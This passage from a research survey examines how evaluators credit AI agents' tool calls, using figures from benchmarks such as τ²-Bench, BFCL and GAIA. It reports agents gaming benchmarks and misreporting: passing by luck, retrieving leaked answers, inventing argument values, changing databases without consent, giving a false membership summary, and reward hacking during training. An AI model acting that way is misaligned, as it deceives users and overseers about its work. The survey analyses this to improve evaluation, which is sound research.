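The study then used a judge model to classify what the tool output contributed to the runs, and people checked 40% of them. For DeepEyesV2, the output mainly confirmed what the model had already inferred in 63.6% of the runs on reading text in images, 56.6% of those on charts and 47.7% of those on reasoning. On photographs of real scenes, the tool output most often contributed nothing (63.7%).

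In other runs, the judge found that the tool supplied new, correct information that the agent used. The version without tools still solved 59.7% of these problems for DeepEyesV2 and 79.4% for Thyme. A judge who reads such a call in context would probably accept it, but a score based on gain would give it little or no credit.

In a further test, the researchers kept DeepEyesV2's tool calls but replaced every result with an empty placeholder. Removing the content of the results made no difference to whether the answer was right on 83–94% of questions, depending on the type of task.

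Some of the 9% that changed in each direction may have changed by chance, since a single pair of runs isn't enough to separate a tool's effect from ordinary variation. The figures also probably understate what search adds to questions about recent events, because a search can supply facts the model has never seen, while a cropped picture contains nothing that wasn't in the original.

### Right answers from memory

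The main weakness of rollout labels is that many methods don't subtract the chance of success before the step, and check only whether a continuation ends correctly. *SCAN* (2025), which tries to clean up such labels, counts a step as correct if at least one rollout reaches the right answer. It acknowledges that the label then reflects what the model generating the rollouts can achieve from that point, which may differ from whether the step was right.

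Suppose an agent makes a useless search and would recall the answer in a quarter of its continuations. The chance that at least one of 16 continuations succeeds is $1-0.75^{16}$, or 99%. The useless search is therefore almost certain to count as correct, and sampling more continuations makes this mistake more likely.

The same thing happens when the agent repairs an error. In run C, the agent would notice the mistake in most continuations after the Harbour Bridge search and still reach Copenhagen. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes this problem in mathematics and, as a remedy, divides the chance of success after a step by the chance with no steps. In the example with 4 and 12 successes out of 16, the ratio would be 3 if the call were the first step, and for run B it would be 1.

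In *Supervising the search process produces reliable and generalizable information-seeking agents*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared different labels for training critics, models that score a search agent's possible next actions so that it can take the best one. They trained the critics on questions from one dataset and tested the agents on another, 2WikiMultihopQA. They scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the labelled answer. The agent scored 49.6% with a critic trained on rollout labels, 55.6% with one trained only on final outcomes and 57.9% with one trained on GPT-4o's judgements of each step.

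Xiong and colleagues attribute the rollouts' poor result to irrelevant searches getting credit when the agent reached the right answer from memory or by coincidence. GPT-4o was told to assume that the agent had no prior knowledge of the subject, which guarded against this.

Subtracting the chance of success before the call wouldn't have solved the problem. A critic compares several actions from the same point, so the subtraction lowers all their scores equally and leaves their order unchanged. If the agent can answer from memory, it will succeed about as often after a poor query as after a good one, and which query looks better may depend on sampling noise.

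Memory probably isn't the whole explanation. Labels based only on final outcomes also reward remembered answers, yet they produced a better critic. Rollout labels have also done badly in mathematics, where there are no searches to skip. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), models trained on rollout labels were worse at finding errors than models trained on labels from people or from another language model, despite having the most training data. Noise and mistakes that later steps repair may account for some of the gap in both settings.

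### What outcomes alone can reveal about a step

Rollouts create new outcomes from a chosen point in a run. Someone who has only finished runs and their final-answer labels could instead compare many runs. If runs with a certain kind of search succeed more often than similar runs without it, the search probably helps.

*The Critical Horizon* calculates how many runs this takes. Let $\Delta^2$ measure how far a good and a bad version of step $t$ differ in the situations they lead to, and let $\eta$ be the largest share of that difference that survives each later step. In a process with $H$ steps, at most $\eta^{H-t}\Delta^2$ of the difference is left in the outcome. To tell the two versions apart with a total error rate of at most $\epsilon$, one needs at least

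$$n\ge\frac{(1-\epsilon)^2}{\eta^{H-t}\Delta^2}$$

runs. The table shows this minimum for $\Delta^2=0.1$, leaving out the factor $(1-\epsilon)^2$, which is close to 1 for small error rates.

| Steps left before the outcome | Runs needed, $\eta=0.9$ | Runs needed, $\eta=0.7$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17 | 59 |
| 10 | 29 | 354 |
| 20 | 82 | 12,500 |
| 40 | 677 | 15.7 million |

With a million runs, one could assess steps up to about 110 steps before the outcome if $\eta$ is 0.9, but only up to about 32 if $\eta$ is 0.7. Doubling the number of runs extends this range by 6.6 steps in the first case and 1.9 in the second.

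$\eta$ depends on how easily an agent moves between good and bad situations. If an agent is either on track or off track and has a 5% chance of switching at each step, $\eta$ is $(1-2\times0.05)^2$, or 0.81. An agent that often recovers from mistakes has a lower $\eta$, so its final answers contain less information about its early calls. The same problem affects rollouts, because a good early call adds little to the chance of success if later steps usually make up for a bad one.

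Jia and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion. They show that one can fit a reward for each step so that the rewards along a run add up to its outcome. This takes more runs than learning from true step labels, but by at most a polynomial factor in the length of the run. The result depends on coverage, meaning that the important situations and actions must appear in the data often enough, and in enough different runs, to separate their effects.

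The two results are compatible, because *The Critical Horizon* deals with long processes in which the required coverage grows exponentially with length. A language-model agent's run may well be such a process. If the agent's situation at each step is the whole transcript so far, almost no two runs share a situation, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of coverage then loses most of its advantage. Learning from such data requires grouping transcripts that mean the same thing, such as all those in which the agent has identified the architect but not yet the birthplace.

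*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives a less drastic estimate under different assumptions. It finds that learning from outcomes takes about 6.7 times as many examples as learning from step labels when chains have 20 steps, and about 21.7 times as many when they have 100.

A few intermediate labels can reduce the number of runs needed. In *The Critical Horizon*, a check partway through a run shortens the distance over which information about a step has to survive. With 40 steps left and an $\eta$ of 0.7, a check at the halfway point lowers the minimum number of runs from 15.7 million to 12,500. On a long research question, the check could simply be whether the agent had identified the right person by then.

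## Whether a correct answer shows that the calls were correct

Path credit would label every call accurately if agents never succeeded by luck, never recovered from a mistake and never failed after a good call. Fan and colleagues' human step labels can show how far real runs depart from these conditions, because they give the number of steps of each kind on successful and failed runs.

### Path credit against human labels

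The labelled runs come from four sets of tasks, 250 from each. In HotpotQA, the agents search a copy of Wikipedia to answer questions that require several facts. GAIA's questions require the web and local files. BFCL, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, gives an agent a series of requests to carry out with software tools, and τ²-Bench simulates customer-service conversations.

Fan and colleagues published the first three columns of figures below. They don't calculate path credit, so the last two columns are new calculations from those figures.

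| Task set | Incorrect steps on successful runs | Neutral steps on successful runs | Correct steps on failed runs | Pooled path credit | Steps labelled correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 14.0% | 3.7% | 25.5% | 48% | 53% |
| GAIA | 12.4% | 6.7% | 27.1% | 20% | 38% |
| BFCL | 3.8% | 4.3% | 64.3% | 45% | 77% |
| τ²-Bench | 8.0% | 2.6% | 47.3% | 45% | 66% |

On HotpotQA, 161 runs succeeded, with an average of 2.7 steps, and 89 failed, with an average of 5.2. That makes about 435 steps on successful runs and 463 on failed ones, so pooled path credit is

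$$\frac{435}{435+463}\approx 48\%.$$

The annotators marked 82.3% of the steps on successful runs as correct, and 25.5% of those on failed runs. The labelled share of correct steps is therefore

$$\frac{0.823\times435+0.255\times463}{435+463}\approx\frac{358+118}{898}\approx 53\%.$$

About 77 steps receive false credit and 118 miss credit they deserve. Across all four task sets, missed credits outnumber false ones by nearly six to one. Path credit therefore understates step accuracy in these data, by 5 points on HotpotQA and by 32 on BFCL. On BFCL it mislabels about 39% of steps, while marking every step correct would mislabel only 23%.

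These results are approximate. The published averages are rounded and imply about 8,670 steps, 2% more than the 8,509 in the dataset. A step is also any message from the agent, including its final answer, so the figures don't describe tool calls alone. If every HotpotQA run ended with one answer message, marked correct on successful runs and incorrect on failed ones, then excluding those messages would give a path credit of 42% and a labelled accuracy of 49%. Path credit would still understate accuracy, but the false-credit rate would rise from 18% to 28%, because the correct answer messages would no longer offset some of the bad calls.

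Without the error-propagation rule, the annotators would probably have found even more good steps on failed runs. They also worked from complete runs, and if knowing the outcome influenced them, their labels would agree with path credit more often than they should.

The direction of the error also depends on how often agents succeed. With HotpotQA's error rates, path credit would overstate accuracy once more than about 59% of steps were on successful runs. On BFCL, the threshold would be about 89%. Path credit could therefore overstate a stronger agent's accuracy and understate a weaker agent's on the same questions. The error also depends on the formula. Averaged per run, path credit on HotpotQA is 64%, while labelled accuracy is roughly 62% if long and short runs have similar shares of correct steps.

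The table combines five agents, so it can't show whether path credit would rank them correctly. If two agents had the same error rates, a ten-point gap in path credit would mean a gap in step accuracy of about six points on HotpotQA and three on BFCL. If one agent was luckier, path credit could rank the wrong one higher, as with the guesser and the careful agent.

### Good calls before a wrong answer

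The task sets differ so much partly because agents fail at different points. Fan and colleagues found that many first errors on HotpotQA and GAIA came at the first step, often because the agent made an invalid tool call or had no workable search strategy. On τ²-Bench, first errors tended to come later, when the agent broke a policy or misunderstood a new request, so a long conversation can fail after many good steps.

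*Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026) shows missed credit directly, because its experiment keeps the call the same and changes only what happens afterwards. The agents answered multiple-choice questions with PHREEQC, a program that simulates water chemistry and always gives the same output for the same input. The researchers stopped GPT-5.2's runs after the first successful simulation and continued each one in two ways. In one, the agent was shown the simulator's report. In the other, it received a table of contents and had to open the report itself.

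The agent answered 131 questions three times each in two versions of the task. It was correct in 280 of 393 runs (71.2%) when it saw the report directly, and in 243 (61.8%) when it had to open the report. Path credit would therefore accept the simulation more often in the first version, even though the simulation was identical in each pair of runs.

Much of the loss came from a reading error. The agents often skipped the report and read a file they had created, which gave the same result with more digits. In one case, GPT-5.1 had to choose between a pH of 2.750 and 2.751. Its file gave 2.75065, and the model cut off the last digits instead of rounding up. Path credit would mark the simulation as incorrect, although it had produced the right value.

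### Right answers without the right evidence

The same experiments offer a direct way to detect lucky success. Zhang and colleagues reran every simulation and searched everything that each agent had read. For questions with numeric answers, let $p$ be the share of runs in which the agent computed the right value, $s$ the share of those in which it saw that value, and $c$ the share of those in which it then answered correctly. Accuracy is

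$$psc+u,$$

where $u$ is the share of runs with a right answer but no right value in view. These "unsupported" answers are guesses, or cases where the agent picked the option nearest to a wrong result.

GPT-5.1 answered 104 of the 158 questions correctly when given reports directly. At most 21 of those answers were to non-numeric questions, so at least 83 were to numeric ones. Its published rates correspond to only 67 numeric answers that were both right and based on the right value. At least 16 of its right numeric answers, or about 20%, were therefore not based on the right value. The same calculation for GPT-5.4 gives a minimum of 4%. Because both figures are lower bounds, they don't show which model had the larger share of such answers.

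Multiple-choice questions make such luck more likely, and so can other tasks with only a few possible outcomes. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that had to set a ticket's priority based on two counts. It chose priority 2 without obtaining valid counts. This happened to be right because the true counts, 20 and 18, did not exceed the threshold of 20. The agent's calls would have passed a check of the priority alone.

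Unlike these coincidences, an answer recalled from memory may be quite reliable, but the agent's searches still don't explain it.

### Choosing an item without checking the alternatives

Agents that operate websites can succeed by picking the right item before they have enough information to identify it. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chung, Byun and colleagues, 2026) introduces ten artificial websites and 1,800 tasks to study this. The sites record which items an agent opens and what information it sees. Many tasks include lookalikes that match the target in search results but differ on their own pages.

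In one shopping task, the agent UI-TARS had to find a dress with a two-year warranty. It opened the first plausible dress, added it to the cart without scrolling down to the warranty, and stated that the warranty was two years. It was the wrong dress, but if it had been the right one, the same careless calls would have earned full path credit.

In another task, the same agent had to find a camping product that weighed 0.3 pounds. The first product had the right weight, but the agent checked the other two before returning to buy it. Path credit would score this run the same way as a lucky version of the dress run.

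An agent that chose at random between the target and its lookalikes would be right half the time with one lookalike, a third with two and a quarter with three. GUI-Owl, one of the smaller agents, identified the target in 43.6% of tasks with one lookalike, 34.5% with two and 32.3% with three. For Claude's computer-use agent, the figures were 98.7%, 90.3% and 89.8%. GUI-Owl's results are low enough that luck could account for many of its successes, though they don't prove that it guessed, since it may have searched well on some tasks and never reached the target on others.

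Some short runs also succeed without luck. In one email task, agents had to find the message that contained "ProjectAlpha006". The reference solution opened two similar messages before the right one. UI-TARS searched for the keyword and starred the right message without opening any, while Fara, another agent, opened only the right message. Chung and colleagues describe both agents as having too little information. That seems too strict, because Fara opened the message that contained the keyword, and a search for a unique keyword can identify the target by itself. Under their own measure of information coverage, such a search counts as a check if the site searches the relevant field.

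### Passing without the action that the task required

A run can also pass even though the agent skipped an action it should have taken. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for this in *Calibration is the Bottleneck*, using BFCL conversations where the right next step was not a tool call. In 200 of these, the user left out a necessary detail, so the agent should have asked for it. In another 200, the necessary tool was unavailable, so the agent should have said it couldn't carry out the request.

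Their measure, gold action recall, is the share of conversations in which the agent takes the required kind of action at least once:

$$\text{GAR}=\Pr(\text{required kind of action appears in the conversation}).$$

If an agent could pass only by taking that action, its accuracy could not exceed its recall. When accuracy does exceed recall, at least the difference between them, as a share of conversations, passed without the action.

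| Model | Asked for the missing detail | Passed | Declined when the tool was missing | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM-2-70b | 8.5% | 74.5% | 17.0% | 76.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 85.5% | 62.5% | 37.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.0% | 41.5% | 65.5% | 52.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.0% | 39.5% | 66.5% | 45.5% |

xLAM-2-70b, a model trained specifically for tool calling, passed at least 66% of the conversations with a missing detail without ever asking for it. That is nearly nine in ten of its passes. The other models show smaller gaps or none, but the absence of a gap doesn't rule out lucky passes. GPT-5.4 asked in 44.0% of the conversations and passed 41.5%, and these could be largely different conversations.

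Such passes are possible because the benchmark supplies the missing detail or tool on the next turn. In one example, an agent made up the value "my_token" for a missing argument and called the tool. The grader skips turns for which the reference contains no call. Once the agent had the detail, it made the right call and the final state was correct, so path credit would accept the call with the made-up value too.

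Such a call can cause harm. In a simulated trading account, the smaller xLAM-2-8b tried to place an order with a tool it didn't have. It placed the order again when the tool became available, which left a duplicate order.

The size of the gap depends partly on how one detects a refusal. Zhao and colleagues looked for particular phrases, so an agent that skipped an impossible request and carried out the rest counted as failing to decline. But in an audit of 78 cases where xLAM-2-8b didn't decline, it had called the missing tool in 92.3%. Both raters in the audit were language models, so their close agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between people would be.

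A gap between accuracy and recall can also come from a reference that is too strict. On τ²-Bench's airline tasks that required tool calls, xLAM-2-8b passed 37.2% but never matched the reference calls. In all 16 passes, the reference contained only lookups. A different order or number of lookups was enough to prevent a match, so these passes may have been legitimate.

However, the model never changed the database in any of its τ²-Bench runs, so it could pass only tasks whose correct result left the database unchanged. Hammer-2.1-7B, which also never made a change, had the same overall scores: 46.0% on airline tasks and 5.3% on retail tasks. An agent can therefore pass many of the airline tasks without changing the database, whether or not it looked up the right information.

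### Successes that break the rules

Some calls produce the right result but break a rule that the final check doesn't test. τ²-Bench's policy requires an agent to get the user's consent before it changes the database. Zhao and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B got consent before 34.2% of its changes on retail tasks, while 50.5% of its changes were part of passing runs. So at least 16% of its changes were made without consent but still got credit for being part of a passing run.

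Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call a run a corrupt success if it reaches the right final state by violating procedure. They tested three models on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench. A run passed their stricter test only if the agent also followed the policy, described it accurately, reported data accurately, did what it said it had done, respected the user's wishes and answered the user's questions.

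| Model | Retail: passed | Retail: passed without a violation | Airline: passed | Airline: passed without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of successes were corrupt, depending on the model and the type of task. These figures don't measure how often incorrect tool calls were credited, because one violation disqualifies a whole run, even if every other step was sound, and many violations were in what the agent said to the customer. For example, Kimi-K2-Thinking told a customer that a flight left at 5 pm when the tool output said 11 pm, but the booking used the right flights.

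Cao and colleagues' breakdown of the airline cases allows a rough adjustment. Violations of the policy itself appeared in 13 of GPT-5's 32 corrupt successes, 14 of Kimi-K2-Thinking's 36 and 23 of Mistral-Large-3's 63. This suggests that about 11%, 15% and 28% of the models' successful airline runs contained a forbidden action or decision. These figures still include some violations that involved no tool call, such as offering compensation to a customer who wasn't entitled to it.

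A call can also contain a false statement. In one run, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up the account, which listed a regular membership, but then transferred the customer to a human agent with a summary calling her a Gold member. The run passed because GPT-5 had made the required lookup and left the database unchanged. But the summary was an argument of the transfer call, and it was wrong. It could have led the human agent to grant compensation the customer wasn't entitled to.

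GPT-5 judged all the runs, including its own. The researchers then checked all 131 airline cases it had flagged and confirmed 93.8–95.2% of them, depending on the model. Few of the flags were false alarms, but the check couldn't detect violations that GPT-5 had missed, so the true rates could be higher.

Sometimes a lucky success comes from the benchmark itself. In another run, a simulated customer wanted to cancel a ticket that didn't qualify for cancellation. GPT-5 refused and eventually offered a new booking, which the policy allowed. The customer accepted in a message that also ended the conversation, so GPT-5 never made the booking. The run passed because the database hadn't changed, and it would have failed if GPT-5 had made the booking.

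### Skipped steps

An agent can skip a recommended step and still reach the right answer by more than luck. In *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026) wrote checklists of recommended steps for 15 GAIA questions and five new ones. They saw agents reach right answers by reading a caption instead of analysing the image, by reading only a paper's abstract, and by doing arithmetic without a calculator. They also note that two errors can cancel out.

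Only the last of these is clearly luck. A caption or an abstract can contain good evidence, and a model can add a few numbers correctly. On one of the new questions, about a Formula 1 race, GPT-4.1 answered correctly but scored 84 out of 100 for following the procedure, losing points because it added up the drivers' scores without running code. GPT-4.1-mini scored 97 but misidentified some of the drivers and gave a wrong answer. Path credit would accept GPT-4.1's calls and reject GPT-4.1-mini's more methodical ones.

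On the 15 GAIA questions, o3-mini followed an average of 44% of the recommended steps, weighted by importance, and GPT-4.1-mini followed 70%. But o3-mini answered 40% of the questions correctly and GPT-4.1-mini 33%, a difference of one question, which is weak evidence about which agent is better. Gritta and colleagues also found that some agents could retrieve leaked GAIA answers from the internet, which would help an agent answer correctly without doing the research.

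### Detours, corrected errors and exploration

A run can include a wrong or unnecessary call and still succeed without luck. In run C of the Opera House example, the later searches fully explain the answer despite the false start, whereas in run B neither search does. Fan and colleagues' table can't distinguish these cases, so the 14.0% of incorrect steps on successful HotpotQA runs doesn't estimate how often agents succeeded by luck.

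Training methods need to distinguish errors from their corrections. *RS-Claw-Evolution* (2026), which trains agents to analyse satellite images, compares several attempts at the same task. A successful run with many detours may score below the group's average, and lowering the probability of every step in it would teach the agent not to correct its mistakes. Raising the probability of every step in an above-average run would reinforce any errors it contains. The method therefore removes the penalty from corrections in successful runs that score below average, and the reward from errors in runs that score above it.

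Other successful runs contain steps that are merely wasteful. The annotators for *CodeTracer* (2026), which traces the behaviour of programming agents, mark a step as redundant if earlier steps had already achieved everything it does, as when the agent rereads a file. One of Chung and colleagues' shopping runs contained both waste and an error. Fara joined the names of two products in a single search, got no results and eventually found the second product another way. It needed 13 actions instead of 9, but its success wasn't accidental.

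Many of path credit's apparent errors may be exploration, which shouldn't count against an agent, but this doesn't excuse repetition. *Agent-Editing World Model* classes a first failed attempt as exploratory if it was reasonable and the agent learned something from it. It counts further attempts along the same path as noise if they involve no meaningful change.

Accepting the objection means counting Fan and colleagues' neutral steps as acceptable. Path credit then looks better on successful runs and worse on failed ones. The false-credit rate on HotpotQA falls from 17.7% to 14.0%, but the share of acceptable steps on failed runs rises from 25.5% to 35.4%, and path credit rejects all of those steps. Labelled accuracy becomes about 60% on HotpotQA, 48% on GAIA, 81% on BFCL and 70% on τ²-Bench, so path credit understates it by more than before.

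Successful runs can contain errors even when exploration alone doesn't count as an error. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) divides 2,790 runs by research agents into segments, each with one local goal. Experts marked a segment as an error only if it contained a mistaken or unsupported judgement that affected the path to the answer. Failed searches, tentative ideas and mistakes from which the agent recovered did not count by themselves. Even so, 36.9% of the successful runs contained at least one error.

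Many of these errors were probably not in the tool calls. Wang and colleagues found that segments in which the agent looked for information were common but had a relatively low error rate, while segments in which it made a decision or wrote its final answer had much higher rates. The most frequent fault was a gap in the evidence, and runs with such a gap failed less often than runs with several rarer faults. If an agent makes a sensible search, reads an inconclusive result and correctly guesses the rest, it has succeeded partly by luck, but the search was still a good tool call.

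## Whether the choice of score changes which agents and training methods look better

An error that affects every agent equally leaves their ranking alone. Suppose agent X passes 60% of its tasks and agent Y passes 55%. If 10% of each agent's passes are lucky, removing them leaves 54% and 49.5%, so X is still ahead. But if only X is ever lucky, Y overtakes it once just over 8% of X's passes are lucky. With pass rates $P_X>P_Y$ and lucky shares $\ell_X$ and $\ell_Y$, the order reverses when

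$$\frac{1-\ell_X}{1-\ell_Y}<\frac{P_Y}{P_X}.$$

Whether this happens outside invented cases like the guesser and the careful agent depends on how much lucky success varies between real agents.

### Eight models on the same software repairs

*AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) compares eight models on software repair. Each run started from a real bug report and passed if the agent's code changes satisfied a set of tests. Across 47 tasks, 1,136 of the 1,815 runs passed.

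A program labels each action as exploration (such as reading files), implementation (editing code), verification (such as running tests) or orchestration (planning and bookkeeping). It then merges several other passing runs of the same task into a reference graph. Runs share a path while they take equivalent actions and branch where they differ, so the graph can hold several good routes. The quality score is

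$$q=0.25\,C+0.25\,K+0.18\,S+0.12\,W+0.10\,A+0.10\,O,$$

where every term runs from 0 to 100:

- $C$ is the share of the best-matching reference path that the run covers.
- $K$ is coherence, which falls when the agent returns to an earlier stage or blindly repeats an action.
- $S$ is the share of the reference's stages that the run matches.
- $W$ measures how similar the order of the stages is.
- $A$ measures overlap with the reference's actions, taking some account of order.
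- $O$ is 100 if the run passed and 0 if it failed.

Sahoo and colleagues call a passing run "ideal" if it scores at least 70, "solid" from 47 up to 70, and "lucky" below 47. By these cut-offs, 20.2% of passes were ideal, 69.1% solid and 10.7% lucky. The last column below is a new calculation from their published counts.

| Model | Pass rate (rank) | Mean quality of passes (rank) | Lucky share of passes | Pass rate without lucky passes |
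|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.9% (1) | 66.2 (2) | 0.5% | 87.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8% (2) | 67.4 (1) | 1.0% | 85.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% (3) | 56.7 (6) | 18.7% | 62.8% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 64.6% (4) | 56.1 (7) | 19.4% | 52.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.9% (5) | 54.7 (8) | 23.2% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 45.9% (6) | 58.3 (5) | 15.3% | 38.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9% (7) | 59.2 (4) | 7.6% | 39.6% |
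| GPT-4o | 34.9% (8) | 63.4 (3) | 4.1% | 33.5% |

Ranking models by quality instead of pass rate changes every model's rank, and GPT-4o climbs five places. But the quality ranking covers only passing runs, so a model can come third while failing 65% of the time. Path credit averaged per run equals the pass rate, and removing lucky passes from it changes the order of only one pair, with Gemini 2.5 Pro overtaking GPT-5.3-Codex by less than a point. But the gaps between models change a lot. Opus 4.6 trails Sonnet 4.5 by 9.5 points on pass rate and by 23 once lucky passes are removed.

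GPT-4o's high quality rank doesn't seem to come from solving only the easy tasks. The quality ranking was the same on the 22 tasks that all eight models solved at least once. When Sahoo and colleagues included failed runs in the quality average, GPT-4o came fourth, and the new ranking put 20 of the 28 pairs of models in the same order as pass rate did.

### What "lucky" means in these runs

A low quality score shows that a run was disorderly or unlike the reference, which isn't the same as succeeding by accident. Sahoo and colleagues used automatic rules to sort the 122 lucky passes into five groups:

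| Group | Runs | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Trial and error | 42 | The agent tries one thing after another until something works |
| Partial fix | 41 | The repair is incomplete, but the tests don't cover the missing part |
| Quick and unchecked | 19 | The agent makes a fix within eight steps and never tests it |
| Different but valid | 15 | The agent takes a legitimate route that the reference lacks |
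| Excessive exploration | 5 | The agent makes a long, unfocused search |

Among the successes, only the partial fixes would clearly fail a better test. In one of the "different but valid" runs, the agent reproduced the bug, repaired it and checked the repair, but it scored 37 because it covered only 11.3% of the reference. In one case of excessive exploration, the agent had a tested one-line fix by step 43 and wasted another 57 steps exploring, but the fix wasn't accidental.

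Some faults that supposedly mark a lucky pass are more common in ideal runs. Regression loops, in which an agent goes back over earlier work, appeared in 47.6% of ideal runs and 18.0% of lucky ones. Blind retries appeared in 44.5% of ideal runs and 39.3% of lucky ones. Ideal runs tend to be longer, so they have more chances to contain such faults, and among runs with blind retries, the lucky ones wasted about four times as many steps. Sahoo and colleagues also list missing verification as a fault in 94.3% of the lucky passes, although 65 of the 122 contained some verification.

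The comparison between models depends on how a lucky pass is defined. GPT-4.1 has the highest lucky share, at 23.2%, but only one of its 26 lucky passes was a partial fix. If only partial fixes counted as lucky, its share would be 0.9%, and GPT-5.3-Codex would have the highest, at 10.8%. Removing partial fixes would rank GPT-4.1 above GPT-5.2-Codex and leave Gemini 2.5 Pro's rank unchanged. Half of Opus 4.6's lucky passes were quick, unchecked fixes, which may reflect both skill and overconfidence.

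The cut-offs are also partly conventional. The cut-off of 47 comes from a different quality score, on which 46.4 best separated passes from failures in a pilot study. Sahoo and colleagues rounded it up and applied it to $q$, which gives every passing run 10 points. A pass therefore counts as lucky if it earns fewer than 37 of the 90 points available for the process. They describe the cut-off of 70 as a reporting convention. When they rebuilt the references slightly differently, the overall lucky share was 8.3% instead of 10.7%.

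The references also share some of path credit's weakness, because a lucky run can become part of the graph, and the program then doesn't count what the agent did in that run as wasteful. On 30 of the 47 tasks, at least one passing run was lucky. Leaving such runs out of the rebuilt references raised the lucky share from 8.3% to 9.2% and didn't change the ranking. But this check uses the quality score to decide which runs to leave out, so it would miss a fault that most passing runs share.

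Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ClawTrack*, avoid this problem by having a language model judge each turn against written criteria for the task. They tested 21 models on 320 everyday and professional tasks. The score for a turn is

$$g\,(0.4\,e+0.4\,i+0.2\,v),$$

where $g$ is how well the turn serves the goal, $e$ is efficiency, $i$ is use of information and $v$ is checking of results. The correlation between process quality and task success was only 0.466. Requiring a good process as well as a good result "filters 21.2% of lucky passes", which probably means that 21.2% of all passes failed the stricter test. That is about twice the share in the software runs, but the two thresholds have little in common. Here too, a poor process doesn't have to mean a lucky result.

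### Outcome credit in reinforcement learning

Path credit is also a common training rule. In outcome-only reinforcement learning, a model attempts a question several times. Training then makes everything the model wrote in the successful runs more likely, and everything it wrote in the failed runs less likely. A widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), gives every word of run $i$ the same credit,

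$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{sd}(R)},$$

where $R_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group of attempts.

For the four Opera House runs, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Runs A, B and C each get a credit of +0.58, and run D gets −1.73. Training therefore encourages run B's search for ticket prices, and discourages run D's two searches three times as strongly as it encourages the identical searches in run A.

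These mistakes do less harm in training than in a score. If searching for ticket prices has no effect on success, its positive and negative credits cancel out over many runs, apart from some noise that slows learning. More runs don't remove the error when path credit is used as a score. An agent that answers 75% of questions correctly from memory would still have 75% of its useless searches marked correct.

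Ma and colleagues tested whether rewarding each call separately improves training. They trained a small model to predict their necessity-times-quality label, and added its prediction to the outcome reward with a weight of 0.05 or 0.01. They then trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 to answer questions with a search tool, using GRPO and an older algorithm, PPO. The table gives the average accuracy on seven sets of questions.

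| Model and algorithm | Outcome reward only | With call rewards | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO | 32.75% | 34.93% | 2.18 |
| 3B, GRPO | 42.33% | 43.49% | 1.16 |
| 7B, PPO | 37.94% | 39.95% | 2.01 |
| 7B, GRPO | 46.90% | 48.62% | 1.72 |

The gains are small but appear in 26 of the 28 comparisons on single question sets. On mathematics problems with a code tool, the averages rose by 1.5 to 2.2 points. For comparison, switching from PPO to GRPO, with the settings used for each, added 9 to 10 points on the search questions.

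So labels on single calls give the model useful information that it doesn't get from training on outcomes alone. But Ma and colleagues measured final answers, so the gains don't show how often path credit mislabels a call. A reward with many wrong labels may still help by making training steadier, and accurate labels may add little if the model would have learned the same thing from outcomes.

Finer rewards can also make training worse. With the 3B model and PPO, a reward based on whether a call could eventually lead to a right answer lowered the average to 31.86%. One that scored search queries for relevance and new information gave 30.66%, and a model that scored whole runs gave 29.90%. Ma and colleagues' own reward also fell below the outcome-only result at weights of 0.01 (32.17%) and 0.3 (30.56%). They seem to have chosen the weight of 0.05 by comparing results on the same seven question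 sets, which would make the reported gains somewhat optimistic.

Naively adding call rewards to GRPO led to reward hacking, where a model raises its reward without getting better at the task. The naive method compared all the calls in a group with one another. Later calls tend to score lower, because they may build on earlier mistakes, so this penalised long sequences and the model learned to search less. The corrected method compared first calls only with first calls, second calls with second calls, and so on. The model averaged 2.36 calls per question and 41.18% accuracy with the naive method, against 2.72 calls and 42.47% with the corrected one. Dropping the later, lower-scoring calls would tend to raise an agent's average call score, so that score could favour the less accurate naive method here, while path credit averaged per run would favour the corrected one.

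### When outcome credit discourages tool use

The problem can also run the other way, with outcome rewards turning a model against its tools. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) analyses a version of GRPO that averages rewards over turns, where each turn is a piece of the model's output between tool results. Let $\bar m^+$ and $\bar m^-$ be the average number of tokens (word fragments) per turn that belong to tool calls, in right and wrong runs respectively. The total credit that tool calls receive is

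$$C_{\text{tool}}=\frac{M\sigma}{N}\left(\bar m^+-\bar m^-\right),$$

where $M$ is the number of turns, $N$ the number of tokens and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards over turns. The total is negative whenever wrong runs contain more tool-call text per turn, even if most runs are right.

For example, suppose three runs each make one call and answer correctly, while a fourth makes five calls and answers wrongly. Six of the twelve turns belong to right runs, so the algorithm gives +1 to every turn in a right run and −1 to every turn in the wrong one. Three calls therefore get +1 and five get −1. If all the calls are equally long, the model learns to call its tool less, although three of its four runs succeeded and nobody checked whether the calls were any good.

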